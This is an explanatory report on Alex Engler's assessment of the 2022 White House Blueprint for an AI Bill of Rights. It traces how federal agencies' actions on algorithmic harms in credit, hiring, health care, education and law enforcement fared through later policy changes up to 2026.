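# Alex Engler's assessment of the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

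## The Blueprint and Engler's verdict on it

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is a 73-page white paper that sets out five principles for automated systems and has no legal force. Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, responded to it in October 2022. He thought it a useful start, but he expected protection to come from agencies that already had legal powers over fields such as hiring, credit and health care. He judged that US federal agencies were making real but uneven progress on algorithmic harms.

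### The five principles

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released the Blueprint on 4 October 2022, after a year of panel discussions, listening sessions and meetings with companies, researchers, civil society groups and high school students. The launch statement, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022), presented the principles as protections that everyone in America should have. OSTP illustrated each principle with real cases.

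The first principle is that automated systems should be safe and effective. Developers should test a system before deployment in conditions close to real use, compare it with the procedure it would replace (often a human one), and keep monitoring it afterwards. They should also be prepared not to launch it. OSTP gives the example of a commercial model for predicting sepsis, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer had claimed and that its false alarms tired staff.

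The Blueprint's second principle is protection from algorithmic discrimination. OSTP defined this discrimination as any unjustified difference in how a system treats or affects people because of race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected characteristic. For example, a hiring tool that had learned from one company's mostly male workforce marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". OSTP wanted designers to look for such disparities before and after launch and to publish what they found whenever possible.

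The third principle, data privacy, would limit data collection to what a task strictly requires and give people a say in how others use their data. Some breathing machines for sleep apnea send usage data to the patient's insurer, which may then refuse to pay for the machine. Patients had not known that anyone but their doctor received this data.

The fourth principle, notice and explanation, says that people should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them. OSTP described an older person with disabilities who lost home care funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The person's lawyer could not find out why until a witness revealed at a court hearing that the state had adopted a new algorithm for deciding eligibility.

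The last principle is human alternatives, consideration, and fallback. People should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate and reach a person who can correct mistakes. Colorado's unemployment system required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone and offered no ready human alternative, so many people could not get their benefits.

The principles take up three pages. About forty more make up a technical companion, a handbook for anyone who wants to put them into practice. For each principle, the companion covers why it matters, what to expect of automated systems, and which laws and practices already apply the idea. The expectations are the most demanding part. On explanation, for instance, OSTP expected organizations to name whoever is responsible for a system and to explain a decision when they make it or soon after. Where the stakes are very high, as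 in criminal justice, it expected them to use only models whose full behavior they can explain in advance. The examples of existing practice are more modest. One is a California law that requires warehouse employers to describe their work quotas to employees in writing.

### What the Blueprint covers

OSTP used a two-part test rather than a definition of AI. The principles apply to (1) automated systems that (2) could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. Rights include privacy, voting and freedom from discrimination. Opportunities include education, housing, credit and jobs, and critical services include health care, financial services and government benefits. The Blueprint defines "automated system" very broadly, covering almost any software that makes or aids decisions but excluding background infrastructure such as web hosting.

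Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint as an adviser to OSTP, explained the choice in an interview with Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press, *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). He argued that people with a stake in a definition of AI will fight over it, and that an organization can call a simple statistical method AI when it wants to sell it and something else when it does not want to talk about it. The government, he said, could legitimately ask who was being hurt. Engler, who took part in the same interview, agreed. He pointed out that many of the models that matter most in mortgage approval or property appraisal are fairly simple, and that a definition built around the newest techniques would miss them. He also saw a practical advantage in letting each agency work out which automated decisions in its field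 were important.

The drawback of this approach is that the test resolves very little by itself. Someone still has to judge whether a system could "meaningfully" affect a person's opportunities, and OSTP had no power to make that judgment for anyone.

### Legal force

Congress established OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. The office coordinates policy between agencies. It also helps review research spending by assisting the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues instructions to federal agencies. OSTP cannot make rules or enforce them. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that its staff could not talk freely to regulators and had to have lawyers present. They could, however, consult widely, try out drafts on agencies, and publish.

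OSTP wrote in the legal disclaimer at the front of the Blueprint that the document "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It creates no right that anyone could enforce in court and does not change the meaning of any existing law. OSTP added further reservations for law enforcement and national security.

Agencies and the White House have stronger instruments than a white paper, and much of Engler's argument turns on the differences between them.

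| Instrument | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper | An advisory office or any other public body | None | The Blueprint |
| Guidance | An agency | Gives the agency's reading of existing law or its advice on good practice; creates no new duty and is easy to withdraw | Advice to employers on hiring software and disability law |
| Executive order | The president | Directs federal agencies, not private companies; a later president can revoke it | Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, under which agencies list their own AI systems |
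| Binding rule | An agency, under a statute and after public comment | The agency can enforce it against everyone it covers | The rule that lenders must disclose a credit score or tell borrowers they are getting worse terms because of their credit report |
| Enforcement order | An agency or a court | Binds the party it names | Federal Trade Commission orders to delete algorithms after illegal data practices |
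| Statute | Congress | Binds everyone it covers, and gives agencies their powers | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act |

The ranking is rough. An enforcement order can have a stronger effect than a rule, but it applies to only one company, and both depend on a statute that gives the agency authority.

Credit decisions show how the Blueprint, existing law and agency guidance work together. Under the Blueprint's fourth principle, an applicant should learn why a bank's model rejected their loan application, but the principle does not bind the bank. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants the reasons in certain circumstances. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, had published its view that a lender cannot escape this duty by using an algorithm it does not understand. OSTP acknowledged that such duties exist only in some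 sectors, and that some of the protections it proposed would need new laws or policies.

### Engler's background

Engler had a background in both data science and policy when he assessed the Blueprint. He had taught at the University of Chicago, where he ran a master's program in computational analysis and public policy. He had also worked on the European Union's AI Act in Berlin and Brussels, according to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's page *Alex C. Engler*. At Brookings, he wrote about how government could oversee AI, including reports on auditing hiring algorithms and on requiring companies to disclose their use of AI, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's profile *Alex Engler*.

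Engler was an outside critic when he wrote about the Blueprint, though plainly a sympathetic one. He later joined OSTP, the office whose work he had assessed, as Assistant Director of AI Policy, and then became Director for Democracy and Technology at the National Security Council, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Welcoming Our New Staff*. In May 2025 he became executive director of a research center at the university on media, technology and democracy.

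Engler thought the Blueprint filled a gap left by the Trump administration. When that administration issued its final guidance on regulating AI in late 2020, an OMB memorandum to agencies, he objected that it lacked a broad account of the harms AI could do. Speaking to Hendrix, he credited the administration with two significant executive orders and with funding research institutes, but said it had never properly set out AI's consequences for civil liberties or the government's responsibility for them.

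### What he praised and what he found missing

Engler published his assessment, *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, on Lawfare, a site that covers law and national security. He read the Blueprint mainly as a detailed account of AI's harms to civil rights, and he approved of all five principles. He thought the demand for safe and effective systems was a fair response to a widespread overestimation of what AI can do, and that notice would help people spot errors and get them corrected. He called the discrimination principle "strongly worded". He particularly welcomed the privacy principle, which is less common in statements of AI ethics, because he thought data collection was inseparable from the harms that algorithms cause. He was also impressed by how many examples OSTP had gathered of local, state and federal governments already dealing with such harms,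 since other governments could copy them.

The principles were not original, and Engler did not claim they were. Most of them appear in some form in nearly every statement on AI ethics. He told Hendrix that he understood why people were tired of such statements, but he thought it was different for the White House to make one, and to do it so thoroughly. This claim about political weight is hard to test, and it holds only as long as the White House stands by the text. The Blueprint is now in an archive of the Biden White House's website, under a notice that the material is historical.

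Engler was more reserved about the Blueprint's coverage. It deals mainly with services to people, such as hiring, education, health care and lending, and he wrote that it gave "relatively short shrift" to critical infrastructure, most consumer products and online information. The text supports his criticism. Electrical grid controls get only a few words in an appendix, the White House's *Examples of Automated Systems*. The same list includes automated content moderation, and the companion briefly describes a platform whose system silenced Black users for quoting racist messages to criticize them. Consumer products also get little attention, although OSTP describes a tracking device for lost items that stalkers used to follow people.

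Engler treated this narrowness as a limit of the document more than a fault in it. In the interview, he said agencies can adapt existing rules to algorithms step by step in hiring, education, health care and finance, where the government has long had a role. But federal agencies have little authority over search engines, recommendation systems and disinformation, so Congress would probably have to legislate. Anyone who expected the Blueprint to restrain the big technology companies was bound to be disappointed, and he thought the title was partly to blame. He said that calling a large advisory document a bill of rights was "probably a communications error", because the name suggested more than OSTP could deliver.

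Engler mainly criticized what the government had left undone. He thought it had paid too little attention to access to education, the surveillance of workers, and most uses of AI in law enforcement, where he doubted that agencies would restrain themselves without mandated direction. He also saw no clear plan for the White House to coordinate the agencies' work, though he did not want it to set every agency's agenda. In general, he expected agencies to make better policy if they chose their own AI priorities.

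### What the essay could judge

Engler wrote the essay within days of the Blueprint's launch, since Hendrix introduced him on 11 October 2022 as having written about the Blueprint for Lawfare "last week". Brookings reposted the essay on 21 November, which could give the impression that Engler had watched agencies respond to the Blueprint for seven weeks before writing it.

Engler was judging what agencies had announced by the day of the launch. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) listed their actions that day. Some of the work was older, since the Blueprint itself cites the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's statement on credit and the advice on hiring software. Engler had been following such efforts for some time and had last reviewed them in February. He also took account of the launch event. The Computing Research Association's *White House Announces New Blueprint for an AI Bill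 of Rights* (2022) shows that the heads of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the departments of Health and Human Services and Education appeared there.

None of these actions can count as an effect of the published Blueprint. According to Venkatasubramanian, agencies were in constant contact with OSTP during the drafting, so the drafting may have influenced the actions, but neither the essay nor the interview shows how much. Engler did not measure whether any action had reduced discrimination or corrected a wrong decision, and he could hardly have done so that soon after the launch. He called progress uneven based on what agencies had started or promised.

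## The agencies he found acting

Engler listed agencies working on commercial surveillance, hiring, credit, health care, education technology and property valuation. In the essay, which Brookings later reposted, he called this "a really significant amount of progress". Much of it had little legal force at that point. Only the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) orders to delete algorithms bound any company directly. The rest was guidance, early steps toward rules, and reports that agencies had promised but not yet published. Engler was open about this, for instance by describing the hiring document as guidance and saying when he expected the education report. But he counted finished and planned work together, and the difference mattered a great deal after the administration changed in January 2025.

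| Action | Legal force in October 2022 | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circular on credit denials | Guidance on an existing statute and binding rule | Withdrawn 12 May 2025; lenders must still give reasons |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission document on hiring software and disability | Guidance | Removed from its website 27 January 2025; disability law still applies |
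| FTC commercial surveillance rulemaking | Advance notice, a step before a proposed rule | Never reached a proposed rule; absent from the FTC's August 2026 agenda |
| FTC algorithm deletion orders | Binding on the companies named | Still possible, but out of favor by March 2026 |
| Health department work on biased care algorithms | Proposed rule, plus a promised review | Binding rule since 2024, with its main duties from May 2025 |
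| Education Department report on AI in teaching | Promise | Published May 2023 as advice |

### Explaining a credit denial

Suppose a lender rejects someone's car loan application based on a score from a model with hundreds of inputs. Without an explanation, the applicant cannot tell whether the lender used wrong information, whether a different application might succeed, or whether the model discriminates. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed this situation a few months before the Blueprint came out. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains what the lender must do under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, the binding rule that implements it.

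The lender has to give the applicant specific reasons in writing, or explain how to get them. The same duty applies if a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. The letter must state the principal reasons for the decision, and the lender cannot just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. If the lender used a credit score, another law requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, but the lender must still give the reasons ECOA requires.

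The reasons must also be the factors the model actually scored. If the age of the car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must say so in the letter, even if the applicant cannot see how the car's age relates to repaying a loan. The bureau provides sample letters with a checklist of common reasons. A lender whose real reason is not on the checklist must add it rather than tick the closest match.

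The lender does not have to explain how or why the car's age counted against the applicant. Engler summarized the duty as offering "a simple explanation", which is slightly wrong. The law requires the lender to give accurate reasons, but the applicant may still not understand how the model works.

Some models are so complex that the lender cannot tell which factors decided the outcome. The CFPB did not accept ignorance as a defense, so a lender could not use such a model if it could not then give accurate reasons for its decisions. Some lenders run a second method afterwards to estimate what drove the model's decision. The bureau warned that these estimates are approximations, that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, and that checking them may be impossible with the least transparent models.

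The requirement already existed in law, so the White House wrote in its launch-day fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability*, that the CFPB had "confirmed" it. In September 2023 the bureau added a second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03*, which dealt with lenders that use AI and then pick inaccurate reasons from the sample checklist.

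The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau withdrew them in a single notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), which covered 67 documents by the count of the National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), an advocacy group. The NCLC also advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court. Rejected applicants still have the same right to reasons, but the CFPB no longer has guidance in force saying that using a black-box model doesn't excuse a lender from giving them.

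The bureau then changed Regulation B itself, in a final rule of 22 April 2026. According to the CFPB's official summary, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, ECOA no longer supports disparate impact claims. In such a claim, a borrower argues that a neutral-looking policy shuts out a protected group without a good business reason, whether or not the lender meant it to. The bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and stopped lenders from using race or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programs. The summary mentions no change to the duty to explain a denial, which Regulation B still covers. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by its audit office.

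This rule could matter more to the applicant than the loss of the circular. The letter would still name the car's age as a reason. But if that factor excluded one racial group far more often than others, the pattern would no longer count as discrimination under the bureau's rule unless the lender intended it. Civil rights groups are challenging the change in court, starting with the National Fair Housing Alliance (WRE News, *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

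### Hiring software and disability

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against discrimination at work. On 12 May 2022 it published guidance on how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to employers that use software to choose or assess workers, as the National Law Review reported. The Justice Department released a companion document. Both agencies were concerned that common screening tools often put disabled applicants at a disadvantage. GovCIO Media's *New EEOC, DOJ Guidance Targets Hiring Discrimination in AI Tech* gives the example of timed computer-based skills tests, which may measure how fast someone can use a mouse when the job hardly requires one.

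The document was guidance on an existing ban, and the EEOC had little power over the companies that sell the software. A year later, in May 2023, the EEOC added a document on hiring software and discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics.

The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website on 27 January 2025, a week after the new administration took office, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025). *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth, shows that the EEOC removed both the disability document and the later one. TechTarget reported that the EEOC acted because President Trump had revoked earlier orders on AI and because it wanted its material to fit his new order. One page on AI and disability stayed online, but the National Law Review found that its links to the guidance and to the tips for workers were dead.

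Employers' legal duties did not change. The law firm Cooley reminded them in *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) that disability, age and civil rights laws still cover hiring software. The EEOC had made the same point in a court brief supporting Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled job seeker over 40 who says that software from the company Workday repeatedly rejected him. The experts consulted for Cullen's *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (2025) advised companies to carry on as before.

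The government is now less likely to bring a case. Seyfarth reported that the EEOC had eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labor economists, who can show that a tool rejects one group more often than another when nobody intended it to. Applicants cannot easily replace these analysts, although employers can still find the deleted guidance elsewhere.

### The FTC's surveillance rule

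Companies collect large amounts of data about people and use it to target them, set their prices and sort them into groups. The FTC's main tool against abuses is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency had mostly applied this law case by case, but on 11 August 2022 it announced that it was considering general rules on commercial surveillance and data security, with algorithmic discrimination among the subjects. The White House described the effort as "exploring rules".

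Engler called the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022) a "proposed rulemaking", but it is an advance notice, in which an agency asks the public about a problem and whether it should write rules at all. The Congressional Research Service's *FTC Considers Adopting Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rules* (2022) told Congress that the process "may result in rules". The FTC would still have had to publish a draft rule, take more comments and offer a public hearing. In *The FTC's Privacy Rulemaking* (2022), the lawyers Rich, Hutnik and colleagues noted that the commissioners had split three to two on issuing the notice, and they thought a rule was unlikely any time soon.

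They were right. In the spring of 2025, the FTC's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* still listed a "potential" rule on commercial surveillance. The equivalent list in the August 2026 *Regulatory Agenda* leaves it out. The omission is not a formal termination, because the list covers only rulemakings likely to affect small businesses. But the FTC has also turned against rulemaking in general. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities (2026)*, it criticized the previous administration's "overactive rulemaking" and promised to concentrate on enforcing existing law. The statement also includes the surveillance rule, which the FTC had never adopted, among the rules and guides that members of the public raised when the White House asked which regulations to rescind or replace.

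The FTC also announced in August 2026 that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims, because it believes that neither ECOA nor Section 5 allows them. A rule on algorithmic discrimination would probably have needed that legal theory. The FTC said it would still pursue lenders that deliberately treat people differently. It is also rescinding its 2023 policy on biometric information, such as face scans, partly because it thinks companies hold back new technology for fear of disparate-impact accusations. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators in April 2026 that the agency must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*).

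### Orders to delete algorithms

The FTC's deletion orders were the strongest item on Engler's list. They address a weakness in ordinary privacy enforcement, which is that a company made to delete illegally obtained data keeps most of the data's benefit if it has already used the data to train a model. The FTC therefore began requiring companies to delete the model too, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a commissioner, argued that a company should not profit from illegal data or from anything built with it. The law firm Mintz (2024) quoted her as tracing the authority for this remedy to the FTC's general power to order relief that fits the violation.

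The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested Facebook users' data. The agency later used it against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and had kept the pictures and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that Everalbum had to delete the images and also the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' uploads.

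Deleting a model makes sense when the company should never have had the data used to train it. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a scholarly critique, describes how regulators and litigants later demanded deletion where the harm came from how someone used a model, and concludes that the remedy is often inappropriate. Of the Blueprint's principles, deletion helps data privacy most, and it helps much less when a person needs a wrong decision corrected.

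The FTC can still order deletion but seems less willing to do so. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said people see deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", though every option remained available. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match over their use of personal data. Senator Maria Cantwell complained at the April hearing that the settlement only ordered the companies not to deceive people in future.

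The FTC may also change orders already in place. After giving up disparate-impact claims, it reviewed its past settlements and changed what three companies or groups of companies had to do, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*.

### Bias in health care algorithms

Hospitals and insurers use algorithms to decide who gets extra care. These algorithms can disadvantage some racial groups without using race. For example, a model that uses past medical spending to measure need will underestimate the needs of patients who could not get care before.

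Engler credited the Department of Health and Human Services with efforts against algorithmic bias in health care. The department would first review the evidence, then publish principles for health care algorithms, and possibly act through Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. His summary left out the department's most forceful step, a proposed rule that would ban discrimination through algorithms in clinical decisions, although the White House fact sheet listed it. The department based the rule on Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money.

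This proposal did become binding. The department issued the final rule in May 2024 and extended it from clinical algorithms to almost any tool that supports decisions about patient care, including paper flowcharts. Hospitals, insurers and others under the rule must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Both duties took effect on 1 May 2025. The department's research agency had published the promised evidence review in December 2023.

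The rule's "reasonable efforts" standard leaves a lot to judgment, and the duty to search covers only tools that use a protected characteristic directly, so the spending model above could fall outside it. A general ban on discriminating through such tools still applies to that model. It is unclear whether the current administration has changed this part of the rule or is enforcing it. To repeal it, the department would normally need a new rulemaking with public comment, as the CFPB did for Regulation B. The CFPB and the EEOC dropped their guidance without needing one.

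### AI in teaching

Engler thought the Education Department was behind the other agencies. The White House acknowledged that schools were already using software that monitored students and sometimes wrongly flagged them for cheating. As of October 2022, the department had promised to release recommendations on AI in teaching and learning by early 2023. Engler counted this as a new initiative. The recommendations were supposed to define what makes an educational model safe, fair and effective, and to build on existing rules for student data. The department's plans did not cover the algorithms that help set what students pay for college.

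The department published the report in May 2023. It advised schools to keep teachers and other people in charge of important decisions, and it called for guidelines specific to education. The report did not require schools or software companies to do anything. In July 2025, under the new administration, the department sent schools guidance on how they could spend federal grants on AI.

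## Where he found agencies lagging

The Education Department's plans left out college pricing algorithms, which Engler had written about in 2021. Colleges use this software to predict whether an admitted student will enroll at a given price, then adjust the scholarship they offer. A student who seems likely to enroll anyway may get a smaller scholarship.

In the essay that Brookings reposted, Engler wrote that at the Blueprint's launch, Education Secretary Miguel Cardona explained the risks of AI less clearly than the heads of the other agencies and had less concrete work to announce. Part of the problem was a shortage of staff. At a Brookings event in December 2022, Engler said you could count on one hand the people at the department working on these issues (transcript of *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, 2022).

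The department's 2023 report was about teaching. The 2024 and 2025 White House memoranda on AI did not address college pricing, because they cover federal agencies' own use of AI, and colleges set their own prices.

### Surveillance at work

The Blueprint warned against continuous surveillance in education, work and housing, partly because it can harm people's mental health. Engler saw almost no agency other than the FTC acting on this warning. The Labor Department's only project was on employers that monitor workers trying to organize a union, so it didn't cover monitoring for other purposes, such as a warehouse tracking its staff's every pause. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) did not appear. Engler thought it could issue guidance on monitoring tools, especially on their health effects and their use in home offices.

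Venkatasubramanian gave Hendrix a more favorable account, saying there was "a lot of rich thinking going on about worker surveillance" at the Labor Department. He had spent 15 months at OSTP talking to agencies, so he may have known about work they had not announced, while Engler could judge only what they had made public.

In Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, President Biden directed the Labor Department in October 2023 to write principles for employers that use AI, including principles on the data they collect about workers. The department published them in 2024 as voluntary advice, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

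### The law enforcement disclaimer

Engler was most worried about federal law enforcement. Agencies had announced no standards or best practices for the AI that federal investigators use, and nobody from law enforcement spoke at the launch.

OSTP had also singled out law enforcement in the Blueprint's legal disclaimer because it said police work involves balancing interests. For instance, telling people about an automated system might reveal sensitive information about an investigation, so notice might need to be adapted or might be inappropriate. OSTP said agencies would still be subject to the courts and to existing policies, including Executive Order 13960. Engler called the principles "especially nonbinding to law enforcement". He did not expect agencies to limit unapproved face recognition or software that supposedly reads people's emotions unless higher officials ordered them to.

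Two other speakers at the Brookings event objected to the disclaimer. Harlan Yu, who ran the technology and civil rights group Upturn, was "extremely troubled" that it seemed to exempt police and national security work, where he thought people needed the protections most. He attributed this to politics and still considered the Blueprint a major step forward. Jerome Greco, who supervised digital forensics at the Legal Aid Society in New York, which defends people who cannot afford a lawyer, called the exemption the most disappointing part of the document. He admitted that police would probably have been hard to persuade anyway, but he thought an explicit exemption emboldened agencies already used to escaping accountability.

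"Exemption" is a little too strong, since OSTP said only that the principles might not fully apply to police work. But the difference matters little in practice because none of the principles is enforceable.

Greco explained why his clients could not rely on the courts instead. Police run a photo of a suspect through face recognition software, which returns a possible match. They put that person's picture in a lineup with similar-looking people, and a witness picks the one who most resembles the offender. Prosecutors then use the witness's choice and never mention the software at trial. The defense can challenge the lineup, but Greco said he had no way to challenge the search that put his client in it, and he wanted a statute that would let him. Venkatasubramanian made a similar point to Hendrix about software that separates mixed DNA samples, because investigators often use it well before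 a case reaches court.

Greco was also skeptical about human oversight. If a sentence turns out badly, a judge can point to the algorithm's advice if they followed it, but takes the blame if they overrode it. He thought a human reviewer would help only if they could disagree with the system without suffering for it.

### Three answers per system

Engler also complained that the White House had not made agencies follow two instructions from the first Trump administration. One was to publish inventories of their own AI systems under Executive Order 13960. The Chief Information Officers Council, a group of agency technology chiefs, wrote the guidance for these inventories and required only the department, the system's name and a description.

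Almost no department reported what Engler wanted to know about its AI systems: where the data came from, what the system was predicting, whether people could opt out, and whether the agency or a contractor had built it. He cited an estimate that contractors build about a third of government AI systems. He told Hendrix that the result was "really quite underwhelming". In December 2022 the government's AI website listed only about 100 uses, according to Federal News Network.

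Engler cared about this because the government has more direct control over its own AI than over anyone else's. If agencies would not properly describe the systems they already ran, he found it harder to trust that the Blueprint would raise standards for them.

### The missing agency AI plans

The second instruction was about regulating AI outside the federal government. In memorandum M-21-06 of 17 November 2020, which Engler dated to December, OMB asked agencies to explain what legal authority they had over AI in the fields they oversee. Engler found no response from the departments of Education, Transportation, Housing and Urban Development, Labor, Justice, Agriculture or the Interior.

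He thought some of the answers were useless too. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had no relevant authority, although it had regulated air quality models since 1978. The Department of Energy said it "has no information", even though it sets efficiency rules for appliances and buildings that increasingly use AI. Only the Department of Health and Human Services impressed him, by listing its powers under 12 statutes, the information it was collecting, and the new uses of AI it was watching, mostly for detecting illness. Engler made some allowance for the Biden administration, which had taken over understaffed agencies during a pandemic, but he wanted it to revive the exercise.

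Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) examined compliance with both instructions as part of a larger review. Lawrence, Cui and Ho's *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023) is the peer-reviewed version. The researchers went through two executive orders and a 2020 law line by line, identified 45 requirements, and searched public documents for evidence that the government had carried them out. They could confirm fewer than 40 percent.

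The researchers found that 36 of the 41 agencies probably subject to the request for an agency AI plan had not published one, and that 168 of 220 agencies and sub-agencies had no inventory.

The inventory figure probably overstates how many agencies were breaking the rules. The order did not make clear which sub-agencies had to publish their own inventory, and an agency without one may simply have had no AI to report. When the researchers used narrower groups, the share without an inventory was closer to half. Some of those agencies were known to use machine learning, which is better evidence of neglect. The researchers also searched only public material, between late October and mid-November 2022, so they would have missed unpublished plans.

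Overall, the study supports Engler, but it rates the answers from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Veterans Affairs as fuller than he did, and it lists 11 health statutes where he counted 12.

Engler told the Brookings audience that agencies lagged because they had not treated the orders as a priority. Lawrence and colleagues thought that agencies also lacked the expertise and staff to comply, and that the instructions were too vague about who had to do what. If they are right, agencies would need more money and clearer instructions as well as political pressure.

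OMB's 2025 memorandum on federal AI did not revive the agency AI plans. It only refers agencies to M-21-06, in a footnote, for advice on regulating AI outside government. The "compliance plans" it now requires cover agencies' own systems.

### The later mandates

The inventories fared better, partly because Congress required them in the 2023 defense authorization act, so a president can no longer abolish them by revoking an executive order.

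The Biden administration also gave agencies some of the mandatory direction Engler had wanted. In March 2024, following Executive Order 14110, OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, which required agencies, including federal law enforcement, to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* shows that the White House followed through on Executive Order 14110 more actively than on the earlier orders. The White House said it had completed 69 requirements due within 180 days, and the researchers could confirm 49 of them.

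The Trump administration rescinded both documents but kept much of their structure. OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, a memorandum titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety.

Agencies must presume that the uses of AI on OMB's list are high-impact, including face recognition in law enforcement, crime forecasting, social media monitoring and risk assessments for bail or parole. Before federal agents use a face recognition tool to identify suspects, their agency must run tests that reflect real conditions and assess the tool's likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the tool, train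 its operators and keep suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also take public feedback and let the people affected appeal to a human. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for their high-impact AI, and they must stop using any system that falls short.

| Duty under M-25-21 | Exempt or excused |
|---|---|
| Publish an inventory of AI uses every year | Defense Department; intelligence agencies; national security systems; most basic and applied research |
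| Apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it | Intelligence agencies; national security systems; small, short pilots; uses with a waiver from the agency's chief AI officer |
| Publish a summary of each waiver | Intelligence agencies |
| Publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036 | Agencies that neither use AI nor expect to, which must state this in writing |

An agency can also rebut the presumption by documenting that the AI's output is not a principal basis for its decisions. In Greco's example, police could argue that they arrested his client because of the witness, not the software. OMB says that AI can be high-impact even when a human oversees the decision, but agencies judge whether their own systems are high-impact.

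### Do agencies comply?

Agencies now disclose far more than they did in 2022. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists up to 23 items of information per system, and nine more for high-impact systems in full use. Agencies must describe the data behind a system and say whether a contractor built it, which answers two of Engler's questions. OMB also asks whether people can appeal the outcome of a high-impact system, but it asks nothing about opting out. OMB published its instructions in earlier years, but the 2025 instructions became public only because FedScoop, a news site about government technology, obtained a copy.

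The 2025 inventories contain about 3,600 uses of AI. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports growth of 70 percent, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 105 percent because it started from a lower total for 2024. Neither figure is a good measure of how much more AI the government uses. NASA, for example, went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects.

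The safeguards are harder to assess. Agencies labeled 12 percent of their AI uses high-impact, compared with about 16 percent in the equivalent categories a year earlier. They presumed another 110 uses were high-impact but then decided they were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analyzed the inventories, called this test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who had worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She would rather ask whether AI plays any part in the decision. Around the April 2026 deadline, several agencies changed their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from systems.

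This test affects which hiring tools count as high-impact. OMB presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that tools that help evaluate applicants are probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

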